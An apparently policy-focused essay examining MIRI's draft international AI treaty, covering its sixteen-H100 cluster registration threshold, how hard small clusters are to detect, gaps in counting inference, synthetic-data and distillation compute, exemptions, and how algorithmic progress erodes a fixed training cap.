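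These reasons would support a smaller number equally well. Eight H100s fill one standard server and would still have cost about $250,000. With a limit of eight, an owner could have one such server without registering it, but would have to register on buying a second. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested this size in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (eight of the most advanced graphics chips of 2024), and both the book's website and Scher and colleagues allow for a return to it.

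With eight chips, the time needed to reach the training cap doubles to four years in 8-bit format. This lower registration threshold would slow an owner who obeyed the registration rule but secretly broke the training rule, but not one already hiding a larger cluster. It would also give inspectors many more small machines to look for.

### Finding the clusters

MIRI chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find. The next table lists MIRI's judgments and the time each cluster would need to reach the cap in 8-bit format. The power figures assume 700 watts for each H100 and leave out cooling and other equipment.

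| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A site with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines and gives off enough heat to show up in satellite thermal images. Sixteen chips could sit in an ordinary office and, according to Scher and colleagues, use about as much electricity as sixteen American homes.

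Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of finding chips by how useful they would be at each cluster size. Satellites work well down to 10,000 chips and are somewhat useful at 1,000. Measuring electricity consumption stops being useful below 10,000. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, a government searching its own territory would rely mostly on compulsory reporting, offers to buy or store chips, and police work such as sting operations and monitoring the black market.

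A foreign government has fewer options. Satellites and power measurements require the least help from the country under suspicion, but they are the first methods to fail as clusters get smaller. Below about 1,000 chips, American inspectors checking China, or Chinese inspectors checking the United States, would need sales records, declarations and access to buildings, much of which the other government controls. Their main independent sources would be whistleblowers and intelligence on smuggling. MIRI rates both as very useful even for sixteen chips, but neither can show that a country has no hidden clusters.

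In its post on thresholds, MIRI concedes that a cluster of sixteen H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". This matters because the two-year delay exists only if owners keep their undeclared clusters to sixteen chips. If the largest cluster a government could hide had 100 chips, the delay would be about four months, and with 1,000 chips it would be twelve days. The protection a treaty gives against a determined government therefore depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find, whatever size the text permits.

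The low limit still has some value. Most owners of twenty or fifty chips are universities and companies that would obey the law, and their declarations would leave inspectors with fewer unexplained chips to trace. The limit also makes it illegal to own an undeclared cluster above that size, so an inspector who finds one does not have to prove what its owner was training.

### What owners and governments must do

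*Article V* of the MIRI draft deals with chips under the heading of consolidation, and its duties go well beyond filling in a form. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find all the covered clusters in its territory, move them to declared sites if necessary, and send the Coalition Technical Body a register. For each cluster the register lists:

- its location;
- the type and number of its chips;
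- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where these exist;
- the connections between the chips.

States must send an updated register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

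Broken and surplus chips are still counted as if they worked. A state may remove a chip from the count only after the technical body has overseen its destruction and received a certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could declare working chips scrap and keep them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody has a reason to repair them in secret.

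Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, once inspectors have installed monitoring equipment. The change would affect smaller owners much more. A university laboratory with 24 H100s in three servers, for example, would probably have to send them to a larger monitored site and use them over a network, although it would still own them. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, because many customers already rent chips in distant data centres. They think physical consolidation is necessary for now because the security features in current chips are too weak for remote monitoring. They cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that ideal security features would take two to five years to develop.

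The treatment of loose chips is lighter. Sets of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents may stay undeclared as long as their owners do not combine them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training. Governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters, and the commentary applies this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. (The wording leaves a small gap. A covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents and the exemption is for fewer than 16, so a set of exactly 16 belongs to neither group.)

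MIRI considered registering every such chip and sale but decided against it, partly because it doesn't expect many loose chips to be missing once governments have catalogued the clusters. Its own estimate of smuggling makes this doubtful. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Most of these may well be in large data centres that inspectors would find. But if even a tenth of the lower figure were missing, those 10,000 chips would be enough for 625 clusters of sixteen. A register of individual chips would cost much more to run, but it would show how many were unaccounted for.

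### Declaring the largest sites first

A single deadline of 120 days gives the owners of big clusters too much time. Training above the cap would be illegal from the first day, but a site with 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, just before its owner had to register it. A site with 1,000 H100s could do ten such runs in the same time.

Scher and colleagues describe an alternative in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would start with the sites that are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, but the later deadlines would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

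An appendix to the same paper reduces this problem by having all owners of covered clusters report to their own governments on the first day and phasing in only the monitoring by cluster size. However, the monitoring would not cover every cluster of 16 to 100 chips until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in *Article V*. A treaty could keep immediate reporting for all owners and allow two years for inspecting and moving the smallest clusters, which would also take longest to reach the cap.

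### The objection that sixteen is far too low

A reader of MIRI's announcement argued that the limit was much stricter than it needed to be. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated how long sixteen H100s would need for one:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,981 years

The arithmetic is right for 16-bit training at 50% utilization. With the 8-bit format that a MIRI researcher recommended in reply, the result is about 1,000 years. Both periods are far longer than anyone expects the agreement to last.

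The reader wanted a limit low enough that a cluster of that size would need about fifty years for a frontier training run, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and arrived at 64 H100s. This is correct on the reader's assumptions, since 64 chips would take about 49.5 years to perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format. In 8-bit format they would take about 25 years, so the limit would have to be 32 chips to keep the time at fifty years.

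The reader measured how long a cluster would take to reach the training compute of late-2025 frontier models, reasoning that models of that size had not caused a catastrophe. MIRI measures the time to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower, and its researcher said that this difference largely explained why the two reached different conclusions. Sixty-four H100s would reach the cap in about six months in 8-bit format, so anyone who accepts the cap has good reason to reject the larger cluster.

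Anyone who thinks the cap should be at the frontier should also find a threshold of 64 H100s much too strict. A cluster of 8,000 H100s would take two years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same delay MIRI accepts for its own cap. The reader instead asked for a fifty-year delay and a tenfold allowance for better algorithms, which brings the number most of the way back down. That allowance may be too small, because at the threefold yearly improvement MIRI cites, algorithms would become ten times as efficient in just over two years unless the treaty's research restrictions slowed progress.

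The objection does show that the registration size depends heavily on the cap. If later negotiators raised the cap tenfold but left the registration size at sixteen, the two-year delay would no longer justify the burden on owners of small clusters.

### Cluster and speed limits elsewhere

Of the other treaty drafts, only the book-site text gives a cluster size, which is also sixteen H100s. Miotti doesn't say how large a concentration of hardware must be before states have to report it, but his upper ban is also at 10^24 FLOP. If his proposed agency counted operations as MIRI does and wanted the same two-year delay, it would arrive at about sixteen H100s too. The Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, sets no cluster size.

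The 2023 US executive order set its reporting size for data centres at 10^20 operations per second, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that the duty to report also depended on networking of 100 gigabits per second. A data centre just below the reporting size could have reached the order's threshold for models, 10^26 FLOP, in about 23 days at 50% utilization. The order was meant to tell the government who had very large machines, not to limit the speed of unreported ones. Spreading work over many small sites weakens any threshold of this kind, including MIRI's.

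Aguirre's second cap, also 10^20 operations per second, limits how fast an AI system may run. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* explains that for a single model working at a steady rate, this is roughly the total speed of the cluster running it. The cap bans faster operation, so a government can't use it to decide which clusters it needs to know about. On MIRI's assumptions and with the same two-year delay, a registration size matching his training cap of 10^27 FLOP would be about 16,000 H100s. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's higher cap allows riskier models, but inspectors could enforce the matching registration rule largely with satellites and electricity records. MIRI doubts that anyone can reliably enforce the registration rule that its own lower cap needs.

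## What the numbers leave uncounted

Even if inspectors could find every cluster, a cap on training would not limit everything that makes an AI system more capable. The MIRI draft counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters but not those that run the finished model, and it is vague about those that produce training data. It also lets people keep using models that are already above the cap, and its technical body may authorise new ones above it. Some of these omissions are deliberate, others are covered by rules that set no numerical limit, and a few look like oversights.

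### Running a finished model

Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference out. They want people to keep the benefits of existing AI services, and they say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures" than controls on training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could confine a cluster to inference by fitting it with slow cables. Checking whether the model is helping a student or designing a better AI is much harder, because inspectors would probably have to read users' questions and the model's answers.

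AI companies already do some of this monitoring, for example to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues do not know how complete it is, or whether it would keep working as models improved. They chose to leave inference alone because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer merely by running.

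The draft has some protections that don't depend on a number. *Article I* forbids deploying superintelligence by any means, and *Article VII* lets the technical body switch off chips whose use it cannot verify. *Article VII* also lets the body limit how fast chips run, to help it tell permitted inference from prohibited work. The body could therefore introduce something like Aguirre's speed limit without amending the treaty, though only as an aid to verification. But *Article VII* applies to declared clusters, and a good model can run on an undeclared cluster.

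DeepSeek-V3 is an example. Stored at 8 bits each, its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, about half the memory that an undeclared cluster may have. Running it costs about two operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If sixteen H100s achieved only a tenth of their 16-bit peak, they would produce about 21,000 tokens per second:

(16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.1) ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 21,400 tokens per second, or 1.8 billion per day

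An owner could use a day's output on one hard problem, letting the model make 18,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picking the best. That would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if inference counted towards the limits, this would be about a seventieth of the Monitored Threshold.

### How much extra thinking adds

More computation while a model is in use can improve its results. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts from which a program selects the best. Developers also build "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task in steps.

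*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warned in March 2025 that these methods might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. It said the main limitation at the time was that many of the methods reached a plateau, beyond which more computation did not help. There were already exceptions, and the paper includes one from ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, where performance did not plateau as computation rose 10,000-fold.

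A few months later, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reported that a very small amount of extra training can let a model gain a lot from longer reasoning. It also cited an estimate that inference was using about four times as much computation as training.

By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) had gone further, calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. If the same ratio held at smaller scales, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP could match one at MIRI's cap. But the hundredfold figure is an illustration, and the plateaus are a reason not to assume it for every task.

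Adding inference to the training total would not work well. When training starts, nobody knows how much people will use the model, and a popular but harmless chatbot would exceed any fixed total by answering enough questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Lowering MIRI's cap by the same ratio gives 10^22 FLOP, a level at which the draft already requires approval. Inspectors could therefore refuse reasoning training above that level if the technical body left such training off the list of permitted techniques. This would not affect the many existing models that reason at length.

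The evidence on direct controls on inference supports MIRI's reluctance. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. He judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, the case that matters most between rivals. These are largely one person's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

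### Operations around a training run

Developers now also spend a lot of computation producing material for models to learn from. An existing model may generate "synthetic data", such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces the attempts it learns from, and a program or another model scores them.

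The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning therefore seems to count, while compute that a different model used beforehand to write training text seems not to. A developer could easily shift compute out of the count by having a separate copy of the model write a large batch of attempts in advance and calling it data generation.

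Another clause covers part of this gap. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give the technical body access to all the training data and code, so inspectors would see the synthetic data and could ask where it came from. They would then have to judge whether it mattered, since no numerical limit applies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover these questions in much more detail and explain how developers should calculate the cumulative total for the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The general rule is to include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

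| Operations | Commission's cumulative total | MIRI draft's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Included | Apparently left out |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out | Apparently left out |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Left out | A separate run |
| Training a model that scores attempts | Left out | A separate run |
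| Training several models whose parameters the developer then merges | All included | Separate runs, with no rule for adding them |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Left out | Separate runs if they adjusted parameters |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Left out | Left out unless they adjust parameters |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Left out | Apparently included |

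In the Commission's example of its rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This is reasonable for a company collecting web pages, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty, since a developer could avoid counting the computation for its own synthetic data by putting the data online before training on it.

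The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer who reported 9 × 10^23 FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^24. Such an error might delay some paperwork in Europe, but under the MIRI draft it could hide a banned run, so a treaty would need to apply the cap to the top of the error range.

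### One model, several totals

Suppose a company builds a small reasoning model that uses all of its 20 billion parameters for every token. The company pre-trains it on 5 trillion tokens. A larger existing model, with 200 billion active parameters, then generates 1 trillion tokens of worked solutions, and the company trains the new model on the best tenth. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates another trillion tokens of attempts and is again trained on a tenth of them. The company had also abandoned an earlier version after using 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP on it.

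Training costs six operations per parameter and token, and writing costs two:

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Larger model writes solutions | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Training on the solutions kept | 6 × 20 billion × 0.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| New model writes attempts | 2 × 20 billion × 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10^22 |
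| Learning from the attempts kept | 6 × 20 billion × 0.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Abandoned version | As stated | 1.5 × 10^23 |

The total depends on the rule:

- **Parameter updates only:** 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **MIRI draft, including the attempts:** 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training accounts for 6.0 × 10^23 and post-training for 6.4 × 10^22, so both are within their limits.
- **Commission's total, with the solutions kept private:** 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap.
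- **Commission's total, with the solutions published:** 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Everything in the table:** 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether this model is legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore depends mostly on the solutions the larger model wrote. These totals exclude the larger model's training. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took another 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, many times more than everything else combined.

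There is good reason to leave that last figure out, since counting it would make almost any model that learned from a current one illegal. But the small model may owe much of its ability to its larger teacher's training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes distillation as separating what a model can do from the original training run. This may be tolerable for MIRI's main purpose, since a small model that only approaches its teacher's ability does not bring the world closer to superintelligence. However, distillation makes it easier to run a model of nearly that ability on a few unmonitored chips.

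A treaty that adopted the Commission's broader rule would lose some of the simplicity that makes operation counts attractive. Inspectors can check a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran. To check the computation behind the solutions as well, they would have to trace the data to another cluster, perhaps in another country. Its owner might have sold the solutions through an ordinary online service without knowing their purpose.

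### Repeated training by one developer or many

The MIRI draft has no rule for adding up the compute used in several rounds of post-training. The Commission's guidelines have one for a model's original developer. They treat the large pre-training run as the start of the model, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model.

The European Commission uses a relative test for other companies that modify the model. They normally take on a developer's duties if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times MIRI's post-training limit. The further training that turned V3 into R1 produced a very different model, but it used roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so another company could have done it without reaching the Commission's threshold.

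The Commission defends a relative test on the grounds that training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a larger model. MIRI's fixed limit has the opposite effect:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 10^23 ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 41 billion tokens
- DeepSeek-V3: 10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 billion tokens

Under the fixed limit, an owner could train V3 on about eleven times as much new text as Llama, so the limit allows the most improvement in models that do a lot with little computation.

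Ten laboratories could train a published model in turn, each adding 9 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's limit applies to each run and the Commission's test to each modification, so neither covers the total. A running total for each model would reveal this training in declared facilities if every laboratory reported which version it started from.

### Models already above the cap

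The draft deliberately lets people keep using the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues counted in mid-2025. It relies on the post-training limit to stop anyone from modifying them heavily.

The draft's exemption for models that existed before the agreement entered into force has no size limit. A company that completed a run of 10^27 FLOP the day before could continue to operate the resulting model, even though its training used a thousand times the compute the cap allows. MIRI expects one to two years to pass before an agreement takes effect, so companies would have time to finish their largest runs first, and the exemption would give them a strong reason to do so. Negotiators could prevent this by exempting only models that existed on the day talks began.

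Old models can also improve while their parameters stay the same. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new way of prompting might make an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for this. However, *Article XIII* lets the body require tests of models "created via declared training or post-training" within the treaty's limits. As worded, it does not cover a model that its owner simply keeps running. This looks like an oversight, since the commentary on the same article uses an old AI as an example. Adding existing models to the article would fix the problem for models in declared facilities.

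### Exemptions for medicine, vehicles and safety tests

*Article IV* allows the technical body to exempt activities that its director-general considers safe, including medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exempt run may exceed the cap under the body's supervision. An exempt run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may instead receive a presumption of approval. The article sets no maximum for exempt runs. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

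Some exemptions are necessary because an operation count does not depend on what a model is for. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the cap just as a chatbot would. It is hard to say in advance which models are narrow enough to exempt. The draft leaves this decision to the director-general, so applicants have little idea what to expect and each veto-holder has an opportunity to favour its own companies.

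The Commission has a more definite test, although for a milder purpose. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A developer can avoid this label if the model competently performs only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, exactly MIRI's cap, that are not general-purpose because they only play chess, sharpen images, simulate the weather or transcribe speech.

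A treaty could borrow this test, which would make some decisions easy. A model trained entirely on weather measurements is unlikely to become a general reasoner. A vehicle model trained only on driving data would often be an easy case too. Medicine is harder. A system that predicts the shape of a protein is narrow, but one that reads patients' notes and discusses a diagnosis has to understand and write language, and training it might produce much of the general ability that the treaty is meant to prevent. Inspectors would also have to decide before training, when nobody can test what the model can do. Restricting the exemption by type of training data would be safer than relying on the developer's description of the model's purpose.

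Safety evaluations need an exemption less often than the draft suggests. Most tests only run a model, so they do not count as training. A test counts only when researchers train a model further to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. An exemption that lets them exceed the cap might allow them to create the kind of system the treaty forbids, so it should have its own maximum and strict rules about who may keep the resulting model.

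### The case against compute thresholds

Several of these omissions appear in a wider argument against regulating AI by training compute. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) was an early example. According to Ansari, it argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for what happens when people use the model. A later paper by Pistillo and Villalobos, which Ansari also describes, lists ways to get a powerful model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it has already trained, or use more compute for inference.

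The events of 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the part of this argument about how models are used. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 showed how much a model could gain from reasoning at length. The claim that training compute is generally a poor guide to risk has held up less well, because the models that worried developers most in 2026 came from the companies with the largest clusters. A high training total still suggests that a model deserves attention, but it has become less safe to assume that a model is harmless because its total is low.

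Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying rules to large developers based on criteria such as their yearly spending on AI research or computation, instead of a model's training compute. They argue that powerful systems often combine several models with other software, so no single model's training total describes the system. They also point out that the criteria for singling out powerful models may quickly go out of date. Critics of a 2024 California bill complained that its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more and more ordinary models as computation became cheaper, and legislators added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million.

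A rule based on the developer would cover much of what the MIRI draft leaves out, because a company's total spending includes synthetic data, failed runs and internal use of its own models. Such a rule would also let regulators examine matters unrelated to any one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal adopts part of this idea by combining a training threshold with a test of revenue or research spending.

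But Ball and Ramakrishnan want to help governments and the public understand the risks from five to ten large American firms. A spending test can identify which firms to examine, but it does not limit what they may build. It would also miss a small group that obtained a powerful model cheaply, and a secret government laboratory would be unlikely to publish its budget. In a treaty, a spending test would be more useful for supplementing the monitoring of declared companies than for replacing the cap.

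### Whether the defence of a filter supports a ban

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. As they argued, a developer can estimate the figure before training, and an outsider can check much of it. They also advised counting only pre-training, but Erben and colleagues proposed a broader count a year later, and the Commission's guidelines now go further by including private synthetic data.

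They argue that evasion is self-defeating because a model trained with less computation is weaker. That argument has become less convincing, since distillation and longer reasoning can both make up some of the lost capability. Even so, Ansari, who is much more critical of existing rules, accepts training thresholds as a useful first check that needs other controls.

A compute threshold used as a filter can tolerate mistakes that a ban cannot, because it starts an inquiry in which evidence about the model can change the result in either direction. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

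The MIRI draft works similarly between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors can refuse a run and the technical body can pause one that looks dangerous. The arguments for a filter support this part of the draft well. They offer much less support for the ban above 10^24 FLOP, which covers even harmless models unless the technical body grants an exemption. MIRI has to justify the ban with its separate argument for caution when nobody knows where the danger begins. That argument does not depend on compute being a precise measure of risk, so the critics' objections barely weaken it.

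These omissions matter more at the bottom of the scale, where the draft neither bans training nor screens it. A developer could train a model of 5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens written by a much larger one, which takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and then run it with no limit on its reasoning. No numerical limit in the draft would apply, and no inspector would have to approve the run. The European Commission could still designate such a model if it turned out to be as capable as the most advanced ones. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would first have to learn that the model existed and then lower the threshold, because *Article IV* allows training on this scale "without oversight or approval".

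## Revising the numbers as algorithms and chips improve

Under any of these drafts, somebody would have to revisit the thresholds regularly. Better algorithms, data and training techniques keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability, so a fixed limit on operations allows more capable models every year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving by a factor of two to six each year. A cap stops the growth in computation but not the gains in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, developers would still get the equivalent of three times more computation annually under the cap, compared with fifteen times more before it.

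### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The figure of three times a year in the MIRI draft comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only their pre-training. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law for a model's prediction error:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" model size and "effective" data, each of which grows at a constant yearly rate. The equation therefore treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more training data than it does. The growth rates that best fit past results imply that the computation needed to reach a given loss has halved about every eight months.

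*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate, uses test results instead of prediction error. It gives each model a capability score and relates the score to training computation:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is the gain from more computation, and b covers everything else. The central estimates are that b rises by 0.297 a year and that k is 0.168. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on k, which differs between families of models, and its full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. For models at the frontier of capability, the central estimate is 9 and the range is 3 to 40.

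The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and comes from a line fitted through the models that were the most efficient of their time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found a factor of 16 to 26 reasonable for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but considered it an overestimate of algorithmic progress. Distillation is one likely reason, because a small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient if the large model's training compute isn't counted.

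The table shows how many FLOP it would take today to train a model as capable as one from a future run at the cap. The last column gives the time until an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly rate | What the estimate measures | Cap's worth after 1 year | Cap's worth after 2 years | Years until 10^22 is worth 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
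| 3× | Pre-training needed for a given prediction error | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Training needed for a given capability score | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 16× | Training needed to match a level already reached (low estimate) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| 60× | The same (high estimate) | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 |

After two years of algorithmic progress at the lowest rate, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one using nearly 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, it would be equivalent to one using almost as much compute as the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

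These rows measure different quantities. Ho and colleagues' rate excludes post-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement, so it probably understates how fast models' overall ability is improving. MIRI's rates describe how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. The last row's figure, 3.6 × 10^27, is about seven times the largest training runs of late 2025, so no model existed at that level for developers to catch up with.

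The catch-up rate is relevant if negotiators worry that many more developers will be able to copy the best models trained before the treaty. If they worry instead about a model that goes beyond anything trained before, they need to know how far developers can advance the frontier with a fixed amount of computation. The ninefold estimate for frontier models comes closest to measuring this, but its range is too wide to support a timetable.

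The figure of three is less well established than the several other estimates near it suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three sources with rates of about three to four times a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei. Another, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), measures the operations needed to run a model, not to train it. It takes the fall in the price of using open-weight models and divides out the fall in hardware prices. Training efficiency and running efficiency could easily change at different rates.

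Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

### Whether a cap would slow the erosion

The past rates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and a cap would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this matters. An earlier estimate put the total algorithmic gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. The 2025 paper finds that at a very small scale of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only about 20 times, less than the 32 times it attributes to better hardware over the same period. At the training scales of 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale)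 came from the move from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an invented example of an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP would keep developers from getting the largest savings, and the cap would weaken more slowly than history suggests.

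I would not rest a treaty on that, though.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP is already large enough to benefit from every gain in the historical record, and MIRI's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest that efficient models were still improving fast. Inspectors could also miss the importance of a method that helps only at large scale, because it would show little benefit in small experiments.

### Freezing the methods

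Scher and colleagues respond by trying to stop the progress, because limiting only computation would let capabilities keep improving through algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink to a third of its size each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Based on MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware, an ordinary PC would reach the limit in roughly three and a half to five years.

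Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computation needed, equal to about two years of progress. The next such invention might come with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation than present methods.

*Article VIII* therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems, or dramatically reduce the computation they need;
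- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted work as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor controlled work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

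The AI Technique Whitelist applies the same idea to individual runs. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only listed methods, which MIRI expects to be algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the list works, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty's tenth year would produce a model about as capable as one from its first year. But the list applies only once the treaty takes effect, and the table shows how much the cap could loosen in the one or two years before that.

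The wording of the research ban also leaves a gap for small improvements. A 10% improvement is hardly dramatic, but one every month compounds to about 3.1 times a year, the rate the ban is supposed to stop. The commentary says that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The article should include this requirement too, or limit the total gain.

Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. The draft's controls can cover methods of selecting and generating data, and inspectors see the training data for monitored runs. But a developer could apply an old, approved method to better data, such as text written by a stronger model. A list of restricted techniques would not prevent this unless it also restricted the data.

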